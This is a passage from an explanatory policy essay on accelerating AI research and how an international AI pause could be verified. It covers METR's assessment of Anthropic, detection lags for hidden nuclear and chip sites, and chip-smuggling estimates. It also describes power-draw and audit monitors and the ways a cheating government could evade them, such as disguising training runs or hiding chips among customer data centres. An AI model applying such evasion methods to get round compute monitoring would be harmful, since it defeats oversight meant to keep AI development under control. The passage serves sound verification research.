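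METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better evidence, because Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this surprised even informed forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

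Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The remaining public evidence is mainly a chart of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

Doubling the speed of progress takes far more than twice the labour. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

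A model's capability depends on both training compute and software. If compute kept growing at its usual rate, software must have improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to have doubled, or 2 to 3 times as fast allowing for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the required increase is larger still. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase, as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, twelvefold.

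Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. If the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year under Cotra's simplest extrapolation.

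### What a doubling of speed proves

The theory depends on more than a one-off speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment as strong evidence that full automation is near but moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

The doubling is evidence against the most extreme version of the objection about experiments. Progress sped up while training compute grew no faster, so extra labour can help. In the table above, software progress running at 2.5 times its old speed is impossible with an elasticity of 0.5, where the limit is 2, but possible with 0.67, where the limit is 4 and an explosion would soon stall. Davidson considers limits of several times today's pace more plausible than the extreme view, and the new evidence doesn't test them. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several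 possible bottlenecks.

Even without any further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. That would cut a breakout time of 24 months to between 8 and 12 months, less than the 15 months needed in the earlier example for detection (9 months) and response (6 months).

Others doubt that AI labour caused the speed-up at all. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress had already doubled in speed in 2024. AI was too weak to do much research at the time. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun to train models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Anthropic's speed-up came a year or so later and was about the same size, so it could have come from the same change in training.

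The public scores fit this explanation about as well as they fit METR's. METR accepts that other factors probably helped in late 2025, but it thinks AI labour explains most of the continued pace, for reasons that Anthropic redacted. METR's view probably deserves more weight because it saw the internal data. Davidson notes that if AI labour did not cause the acceleration, progress was probably easier than people thought, unless hiring or compute for experiments also sped up. That would raise the estimate of r, and a covert project would also benefit from easier progress.

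### Faster gains in pre-training

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, the pre-training loss of its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed this loss as a common yardstick for companies (Pachocki, 2026).

Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before its developers refine it, and a lower loss means better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The model's pre-training loss is the average over all the tokens in a test set.

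In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

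A party with a fixed stock of chips could use only some of this improvement. Loss falls with better methods and with more training compute, but a cheater who can't get more chips would benefit only from the methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training operations, which would separate the two effects.

OpenAI's earlier record was also unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that its pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research along with compute it had not been able to use. If gw is right, the recent steep trend reflects catching up and should flatten. Mowshowitz adds that the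 test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period, which may affect the comparison.

The catching-up explanation seems plausible for much of the jump. If gw is right, a company fell behind on one kind of progress, accumulated ideas and hardware it could not yet combine, and then caught up within months. Parties to a pause might do the same on purpose. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a similar concern from Anthropic, that companies could use the time under a pre-training limit to find better ways to train.

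Loss also does not reflect any training done after pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI and stressed that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A cheater could therefore make a large advance without a new pre-training run, starting from a base model that the agreement had allowed it to keep.

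### Dry tinder

A cheater could also use chips that aren't hidden. Davidson has criticised Plan A for accumulating what he calls "dry tinder", because it lets companies keep building data centres while barring them from the research that would set off an intelligence explosion. If the deal collapsed, the companies could switch those chips to research almost overnight.

In Plan A's default trajectory, AI takes two months to go from the level of top human experts to superintelligence. If ten times the compute speeds up progress about sixfold, just as a tenth of the compute slows it about sixfold, those two months would shrink to about ten days. The effect is probably weaker at that scale, and preparing and training the final model could take longer than ten days. But a party would have little left to prepare, because the chips would already be running and the AIs that could do the research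 would already be at the capability ceiling.

Plan A is also more likely to fail through collapse than through covert development. The project puts the chance of collapse by 2040 at about 50%, and the chance that a covert effort reaches the level of top human experts undetected at about 10%. An open collapse would be obvious immediately, but with a breakout time of days or weeks, the response would have to be ready in advance.

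The project proposes placing each country's new data centres within the other's reach, so that a government that broke the agreement would expect to lose much of its compute before it could use it. The idea resembles nuclear deterrence and has similar weaknesses. A government would have to decide within days, based on a political crisis, to destroy machines that may by then run much of the economy. Data centres that a country kept on its own soil would be harder to reach. A government that expected to lose its chips if the agreement collapsed might also start its research before announcing its withdrawal.

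The AI Futures Project wants more legal compute because, unlike published methods, it can't leak to a covert project. Allowing more compute protects against a sneak-out but makes an open breakout faster. Which danger matters more depends on how long the deal is likely to last. The project gives even odds that the deal collapses, which seems to support Davidson's view. It lists as an open research question a version of its plan that would hold AI back mainly by limiting compute instead of algorithms. The project thinks this version would leave less compute available for a breakout and be easier to enforce.

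A halt would also leave some capacity for rapid AI progress in a breakout, because the MIRI draft lets existing chips keep running existing models, and by late 2026 those models already speed up research considerably. That capacity would grow more slowly than under Plan A, however, and the AIs would start further from fully automating research.

A government could secretly use the legal chips for AI research while the agreement still held. At the start of Plan A, companies use roughly half of their 200 million H100e for purposes other than AI research. If a government secretly moved 1.5% of that half to automated researchers, they would have 1.5 million H100e, as many as the project's median estimate of what a cheater could hide. The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that data centres serving customers look very similar to those running a company's own AI agents,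 and that a small group of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. If so, neither satellite photographs nor a count of the chips would reveal the change.

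## How long it takes to notice hidden chips and sites

A covert project that needs ten years can still succeed if nobody notices it until six months before it finishes. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the problem of detection for half a century. They have been good at tracking material in the plants they visit but much worse at finding undeclared plants.

### Deadlines for known nuclear material

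The IAEA bases its deadlines on how quickly a state could make a weapon. For each type of nuclear material, it estimates a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state already has the workshops, has practised on substitute metals and has tested every other component. The IAEA currently estimates that conversion takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal and one to three weeks for pure compounds of either. Spent reactor fuel takes one to three months, because chemists must first extract the plutonium. Low-enriched and natural uranium take 3 to 12 months.

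The deadlines roughly follow these times. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA gives inspectors one month to detect the removal of a bomb's worth of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if the material is still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. These targets determine how often inspectors visit. The agency accepts longer gaps in states where it is confident there is no secret nuclear work.

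Inspection deadlines only loosely match the time a state needs to make a bomb. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the bomb parts well before the next one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also mentions critics who think the deadlines are out of date because modern centrifuges are so fast. If Iran had held enough reactor-grade uranium, even the old centrifuges that the 2015 deal left it could have enriched enough for a bomb in about five months.

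Inspectors can also miss something during a visit. The IAEA plans its sampling to give either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting a diversion. If every visit has the same chance p of catching it, then:

**average lag = time between visits × (1 ÷ p − ½)**

With monthly visits, a 90% chance gives an average lag of about 18 days, and a 20% chance gives four and a half months.

Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA's standard inspection agreement. The IAEA's imperfect detection deadlines probably helped to deter such attempts. A pause agreement could set its deadlines the same way, based on how soon a cheater could do something dangerous with whatever was missing. An annual count might be enough for a thousand missing chips, but the theft of weights for a model that can do AI research would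 need to be detected within days.

### The record on secret nuclear sites

No such deadline exists for a place that inspectors don't know about. Four secret projects give an idea of how long discovery has taken.

| Project | Work began | Others had convincing evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | About 9 years |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2001 | 2002 | 1 to 2 years |
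| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | June 2006 to June 2007 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | Spring 2007 | About 6 years |

Iraq ran part of its nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting. Other governments learned how far the programme had got only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iran's very large enrichment plant at Natanz came to light within a year or two of the start of construction. But Iran later said it had been researching centrifuges since 1985, so the small-scale research stayed hidden for about 17 years.

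Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain on a military site. Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter of 21 September 2009 (IAEA, 2009). Four days later, the United States, Britain and France exposed it publicly (Iran Watch, *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, 2009). Inspectors visited a month after that and found the plant at an advanced stage of construction.

Iran said construction had begun in the second half of 2007. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reports that satellite images contradicted this, with work visible in 2002 and 2004 and continuously from 2006. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) dated the start of the plant itself to between June 2006, when an image showed no building work, and June 2007, when another showed a lot. Most of these images were therefore years old when outsiders worked out what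 they showed. The three governments presumably knew about the plant some time before they announced it, so the true lag may be shorter than the table suggests.

American officials suspected nuclear activity in Syria long before they identified a reactor there. They said they began collecting information in 2001 about nuclear cooperation with North Korea that had probably started by 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Construction of the reactor also began in 2001, according to an intelligence briefing reported in PBS's *CIA Presents New Evidence of Syria, N. Korea Nuclear Link*. A US diplomatic cable published by Scoop (2008) records that analysts flagged the site as "enigmatic" in autumn 2006 and identified it as a reactor only the following spring.

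Israel supplied the proof in April 2007, when the head of the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, briefed the White House on a reactor in the final stages of construction, according to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September. By the cable's estimate, it may have been only weeks from operating, and a strike on a running reactor would have risked spreading radioactive material. The six-year detection lag and five-month response had used up almost all the time available to act safely.

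The IAEA took several more years to conclude that the bombed building in Syria had "very likely" been a reactor. According to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets*, new IAEA reports nearly two decades after the bombing showed that Syria's programme had been much more extensive than anyone had believed.

After Iraq, the IAEA persuaded many states to accept an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places. Baker found no known case of a state building a secret enrichment plant or reactor while under one, although the protocols date only from the late 1990s. The IAEA still relies on national intelligence services to tell it where to look. For 2024 it could not yet rule out undeclared nuclear activity in 61 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened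 across 190 states in 2024*. Most of these states are probably doing nothing wrong, but it takes a long time to establish that a state has no undeclared activity.

None of the four projects produced a bomb, mainly because building one in secret also takes many years. In at least three of the four cases, the detection lag was long enough that an AI project with a breakout time of two years would have finished before anyone noticed it. The record may also make detection look more effective than it is, since it leaves out any site that nobody ever found. Baker thinks there are few of those, partly because a state with a bomb usually wants its rivals to know. That reason may not apply to AI, because a state with a superintelligence might prefer to keep it secret.

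### Where evidence of hidden chips would come from

Most proposals start by tracking chips rather than looking for buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres. Buildings are easy to disguise, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so a few centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work as one.

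**Production and sales records.** New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. MIRI's technical governance team notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count components at each stage of production and check that factories destroy defective parts. A discrepancy should show up within days or weeks, at least outside China's growing domestic chip industry, which other governments can see less well.

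Chips that owners already have are harder to find. Astral Codex Ten explains that auditors would work through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC and then visit the addresses. That could take months, and the records often end at a reseller. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, notes that American rules already require exporters to trace the final user but that enforcement still has gaps, especially around intermediaries.

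Future chips might report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a design in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies shows roughly where it is. A missing chip would then trigger an alarm almost at once. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its position, and most existing chips would need an added processor.

Large AI sites use a lot of electricity, which can help reveal them. The largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That is roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate, 500,000 hidden H100e would need 750 megawatts, but 10,000 would need 15 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a factory. Newer chips make hidden sites harder to detect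 this way because computing per watt has been improving by about a third each year. Chips four years newer would need less than a third of the power for the same computing.

A grid operator sees a new load immediately, but the load only shows that something is using electricity. Someone then has to find out what it is, and a cheater can split its chips among many ordinary-looking places.

**Satellite images.** Satellite images have the same problem, as Fordow showed. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world daily, and thermal sensors can pick up waste heat. Computers can search the images, but Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that automatic detection is still difficult because states disguise their nuclear sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images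 as a supplement to stronger methods. The images are probably most useful for checking tips and for dating sites that have already been found.

Whistleblowers and interviews need little new technology and could be used at once. Baker and colleagues point out that the effectiveness of these methods is unclear, since it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

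A covert project is much more likely to be revealed if it has more people. Suppose each member has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing it in any month. The chance that somebody does so is then about 0.5% a month with 50 staff, 3% with 300, and nearly 10% with 1,000. Real colleagues influence one another, so these chances are not independent. Still, a project that replaced most of its researchers with AI would lose most of its potential informers.

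Monitors could also keep track of the people who would be most useful to a cheater. MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and suggests that a few hundred of them are critical. The team guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its present rate if the 500 best stopped working on frontier AI. If several of these people suddenly disappeared from public life, that would be a warning sign within weeks. Tracking people also becomes less useful as AI takes over the research.

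**Intelligence services.** Spies and intercepted messages have exposed more secret nuclear sites than inspectors have. An intelligence service can work without the suspect's permission, but it often can't show its evidence without endangering its sources, and other governments may not trust what it says. International inspectors can turn a tip into evidence that other governments believe, if the agreement lets them visit the suspected site.

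Counting chips would do little to expose early-stage research. MIRI's team cites a study in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, which is the draft treaty's registration threshold. Such experiments could therefore run on equipment that nobody has to declare. A covert project would need many more chips later to check that its ideas worked at full scale. Until then, other governments would rely mostly on people to reveal it.

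### Chips that are already missing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling has tested how well it can track them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

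Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000 of these chips. This is about the same as the bottom of the range because some of the alleged chips may never have reached China, and most of the allegations haven't been tested in court.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first scales up the documented cases using a guess at the share of smuggling that comes to light. The central guess is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles, which gives about 700,000 H100e. It is reassuring that the two results roughly agree, but both depend on guesses about smuggling that nobody has observed.

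Two cases make up nearly 90% of the documented total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Reporters also found dozens of small dealers in China, many selling a few dozen chips a month, but these add almost nothing to the total.

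The Supermicro case also shows that officials may suspect smuggling before there is public evidence of it. Prosecutors say servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Export officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the accusations public. Catching a smuggler can also expose years of earlier deals, so the authorities may eventually learn of chips they were too late to stop.

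Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal inside China, and many presumably sit in ordinary commercial data centres that a cooperative government could register. But the United States would have no sales records to compare with China's declaration. The two ends of Epoch AI's range differ by 1.3 million H100e, more than twice what the covert project in Plan A's story uses.

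MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape the count under its proposed treaty, but says that nobody knows. Owners might hide chips before the agreement starts, or someone might buy gaming processors and adapt them. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips is already above this range, so MIRI's team seems to assume that most smuggled chips would turn up during registration. Plan A's range for what a determined government could hide reaches several times higher. MIRI's team expects the hidden stock to shrink with time as chips fail and monitors find more of them.

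### Detection lag as a probability

A single figure for detection lag, such as nine months, hides the fact that discovery depends partly on luck. It is more realistic to give each month a chance of discovery. If that chance is p, then:

**chance of discovery within n months = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

| Chance per month | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
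| 1% | 11% | 30% | 70% | 5 years 9 months |
| 3% | 31% | 67% | 97% | 1 year 11 months |
| 10% | 72% | 98% | Over 99% | 7 months |

If a hidden project has a 3% chance of being discovered each month, discovery within ten years is nearly certain, but a one-year project would usually go undiscovered. The other parties to an agreement also need time to respond. If responding takes 6 months, they must discover a 24-month project within its first 18 months, and the chance of that is 42%. The chance of discovering a project in time is 99% if it takes 14 years and 6% if it takes 8 months, which automated research might make possible.

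Nobody has measured the monthly chance of detecting hidden AI chips or sites. As a crude comparison, the four nuclear projects stayed hidden for a combined 19 years or so before they were discovered, which works out to a little under 2% a month. The figure would be lower if it counted sites that were never discovered. Better satellites and wider access for inspectors would raise it today, and a pause agreement that tracked chips from the factory would give inspectors an advantage they lacked in the 1980s.

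### Why the chance changes over time

The formula assumes that the chance of discovery is the same every month, but a covert project is probably easiest to detect at the beginning, when it is buying chips, fitting out buildings and recruiting. Once everything is running, there is less to notice. The chance of discovery may rise again if the project has to replace broken chips, or when the state starts to use what it has built.

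Evidence of hidden chips and sites also accumulates over time. Satellite companies keep old images, and smuggling rings leave invoices behind when they are broken up. An employee may fall out with a manager after years of loyalty, and a new leader may reveal a predecessor's programme.

Uncertainty about the monthly chance of discovery makes long lags more likely than the table suggests. Suppose that half of all covert projects are careless, with a 5% monthly chance of discovery, and half are careful, with a 1% chance. The average is still 3%. Monitors would find 29% of the projects within one year, close to the 31% in the table. Within ten years they would find 85% instead of 97%, because nearly all the projects still hidden by then would be careful ones. A government that has found nothing for several years should therefore not assume that it will soon find any project that remains.

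Technology can make secret programmes easier or harder to detect. Allison and Herzog model secret nuclear weapons programmes as a race between tools for hiding and tools for detecting. Hiding tools improve steadily because they draw on commercial technology, while detection tools improve in jumps, usually after a scandal such as Iraq. In their model, the chance of detection is 98% when detection is ahead by ten points on their scale, 55% when the two are level and 12% when hiding is ahead by ten. Small changes in the balance therefore have a large effect when the two are nearly level.

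In Allison and Herzog's model, detection starts 30 points ahead of hiding, but hiding overtakes it after about six years in the slowest of three AI scenarios. An early and expensive programme of better detectors nearly eliminates undetected attempts in that scenario. In the fastest one, it only lowers the expected number of undetected attempts per decade from 0.40 to 0.39. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking, and its numbers are not forecasts. A pause agreement would face the same problem, since a cheater could use its own AI to help with concealment. The monitors could use AI too, but they would have to agree on the tools with the governments they were monitoring.

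### Why large sites are easier to find

A larger project uses more power, buys more chips, and employs more people who might talk, but it also finishes sooner, so it is not obvious which size gives a cheater the best odds. Suppose the monthly chance of discovery is proportional to the number of chips, at 3% for 500,000 H100e, and research speed varies with the square root of compute, as in the earlier example with an exponent of 0.5. Ignoring response time, the table compares a project that works alone with one that can use every result from legal research running at half its old speed.

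| Hidden H100e | Chance per month | Time alone | Discovered first | Time with legal research | Discovered first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 9% | 8 years | Over 99% | 19 months | 84% |
| 500,000 | 3% | 14 years | 99% | 21 months | 47% |
| 50,000 | 0.3% | 45 years | 80% | 23 months | 7% |

A small project working alone is less likely to be caught, but its work would take 45 years, far longer than its chips would last. If published research provides most of the progress it needs, a project with a tenth of the chips finishes only two months later and is about one-seventh as likely to be caught. Its 50,000 chips might still be too few for the final training run.

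The assumption that a project's chance of discovery is proportional to its size is also uncertain. A suspicious message or a resentful official can expose a project almost regardless of how many chips it has, which would help monitors find small projects. Other signs disappear below a certain size, when power use and purchases look like those of an ordinary business. If an agreement let algorithmic progress continue, its monitors would then have to look for projects too small to show up in chip records or power readings, and would depend mainly on informers and spies.

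## How long it takes to notice forbidden work at declared sites

Most of the world's AI chips would stay at declared sites, where inspectors would know about them but would still have to find out what they were doing. A site with 100,000 H100e running at full theoretical speed would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours and could finish a training run a thousand times larger in less than four months. If an AI agreement copied the IAEA's one-month detection deadline for bomb-grade uranium, inspectors would learn of many runs only after they had finished.

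### Open and concealed violations

When a government expels the inspectors, the other governments know at once, so the margin is breakout time minus response time. Earlier monitoring still helps, because a good record of the expelling government's chips and models lets the others estimate how fast they must act.

A government that cheats in secret lets inspectors stay and hides forbidden work among the permitted work. That work might go unnoticed for seconds or for years, depending on the checks.

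A covert violator fails if the monitors catch it even once, while an open one can attack the monitoring system repeatedly and by any method. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring design, therefore layers several imperfect checks. Three independent checks that each miss half of all violations would together miss only one in eight. The draft borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. But a government that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent lead might cheat even with a very small chance of success, so the checks may have to catch violations almost every time.

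A mismatch in a site's records could come from a hidden job, a memory error or a bug in the auditing software. If the other parties treat every fault as a violation, false alarms will wreck the agreement, but a cheater can pass off violations as faults if they accept every excuse. The working draft recommends testing the system in advance to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on steps of further disclosure that end with a finding that the mismatch was either accidental or deliberate.

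The MIRI draft is blunter and requires operators to switch off any chips the checks can't clear. A refusal would be visible at once and would turn an ambiguous fault into an open violation. However, the United States and China can each veto the technical agency's orders, so either could block an order against itself, though the veto would warn the other.

### What monitors can check

Monitoring of chip use is meant to verify that declared chips do only the work their operator has declared. The simplest methods exist today but either stop useful work or reveal little about it. Methods that would let chips run freely under close supervision are mostly unfinished.

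| Method | What it can establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off and checking that they stay off | That no work is happening | Available |
| Inspectors and cameras | That nobody has moved or rewired the chips | Available |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That large-scale training is impractical with common methods | Available, but better training methods could weaken it |
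| Power and current readings | Whether the chips' activity matches the declared work | Promising in laboratory tests and simulations |
| Sealed records with random audits | Which jobs ran, and on which chips | Designs |
| Rerunning declared jobs | That a job was what the operator declared | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
| Chips that report their own workload | What each chip is doing, without inspectors on site | Probably years away |

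Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. This would require special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a jointly checked facility for analysing the results in private.

Self-reporting chips are the furthest from ready. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods describes a design in which a second, simpler computer attached to each chip monitors it. But the owner controls the chip, so the readings are only as reliable as their protection against tampering. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the secure connections and trusted monitoring software that such readings need "do not yet exist". Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years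 for developing chip security that could withstand a state that wanted to cheat but feared discovery. Installing it in enough chips would take longer.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Seven rely on on-site inspectors, and three include rerunning declared jobs. They think declared sites are an easier problem than hidden ones. Inspectors monitor each chip, so their checks don't automatically weaken when dangerous AI needs fewer chips, although enforcement becomes more expensive as more people become able to cheat. In the worst case, the operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. This is a strong safeguard against concealed violations, but a government that has decided to break the rules openly will not cut the power.

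### Reading the power supply

A chip draws power in different patterns during training and inference, and a sensor outside the chip can measure these patterns without relying on the operator's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. The detection software was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything that didn't resemble it. On the test day it caught all 188 scored bursts of training hidden inside ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

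The experiment used one chip running a small model in a laboratory. At the same false-alarm rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Because large training runs use thousands of chips at once, monitors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving strangely at the same time, but the experiment did not test this.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves something out, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so inspectors know something is wrong. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can run some training themselves to check that the alarm works, though this doesn't expose every kind of corruption.

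Kimpson reports that two other teams in 2026 used labelled examples to teach software to recognise AI training. The software was 97 to 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but its detection rate fell as low as 43% for some disguises that were not in those examples.

A meter on the whole building is simpler than a sensor on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle together, so the site's power draw has a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for this rhythm in simulated data. They caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, they still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

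In small-scale training, disguising a run from power meters required 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result. A six-month run would then take roughly 12 to 22 months on the same chips. If this holds for large models, power meters would both shorten the detection lag and lengthen the breakout time of anyone who tries to evade them.

### Sealed records and random audits

Power readings may show that a chip is running a model, but not whether the model is answering customers or designing a better AI. To tell the difference, monitors need to see the content of the work, which operators are least willing to show.

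The working draft proposes a compromise in which devices on the network cables would turn all the traffic into short digital fingerprints, which change if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the data and give the inspectors only the fingerprints. Later, the inspectors would pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to feed the matching data into a sealed computer that reports only whether the work complied. The system should fit existing chips within months, and the target is to keep its cost below 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a cluster's traffic without any chip that both sides must trust, but leaves open how to judge whether the recorded work was legal.

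Random audits favour the inspectors when a violation is large. If they check a share s of all records, and forbidden work fills k of them, then:

**chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − s)^k**

If auditors checked one record in 10,000 at random, they would have a more than 99% chance of catching a job that fills 50,000 records, but only about a 10% chance of catching one that fills 1,000. These chances hold only if the records are complete and auditors recognise forbidden work when they see it. Forbidden research is hard to recognise because it can look much like ordinary programming.

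### The MIRI draft's thresholds

The MIRI draft requires developers to report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before they start, and bans larger ones. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models, because developers have published the weights of many of them and nobody can take those copies back.

The reporting threshold of 10^22 operations and the ban at 10^24 fit the rule that every cluster above 16 H100e must be at a declared site. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster that small could therefore easily reach the reporting threshold but would struggle to reach the ban.

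A report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the number of operations. The American and Chinese inspectors on site can each refuse permission or demand changes, so honest developers are checked before the run begins. During training, the technical agency can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

Requiring declared training runs to use only approved methods limits progress and also helps reveal secret research. A covert project might discover a better training method on a small hidden cluster and then want to use it on a large declared one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that inspectors reviewing the code would see an unfamiliar method, which would be evidence of forbidden research. Software could do most of the review and pass only the suspicious parts to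 people. To avoid this review, the cheater would have to hide the whole run from the power meters and audits, or train at a secret site with far fewer chips.

### Research that needs few chips

These checks do little to reveal the research itself. The earlier finding that about two-thirds of recent advances needed less computing power than 16 H100s comes from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett listed 36 pre-training advances used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each from the paper that introduced it. About half needed no more than 8 H100s, and roughly two-thirds took fewer than 10^22 operations. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, 1/250 of the reporting threshold, on hardware with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

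A quarter of the advances took almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Testing some of them still required many chips for a short time.

Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 H100s in the world, so the detection lag for early experiments would depend on people who knew about them.

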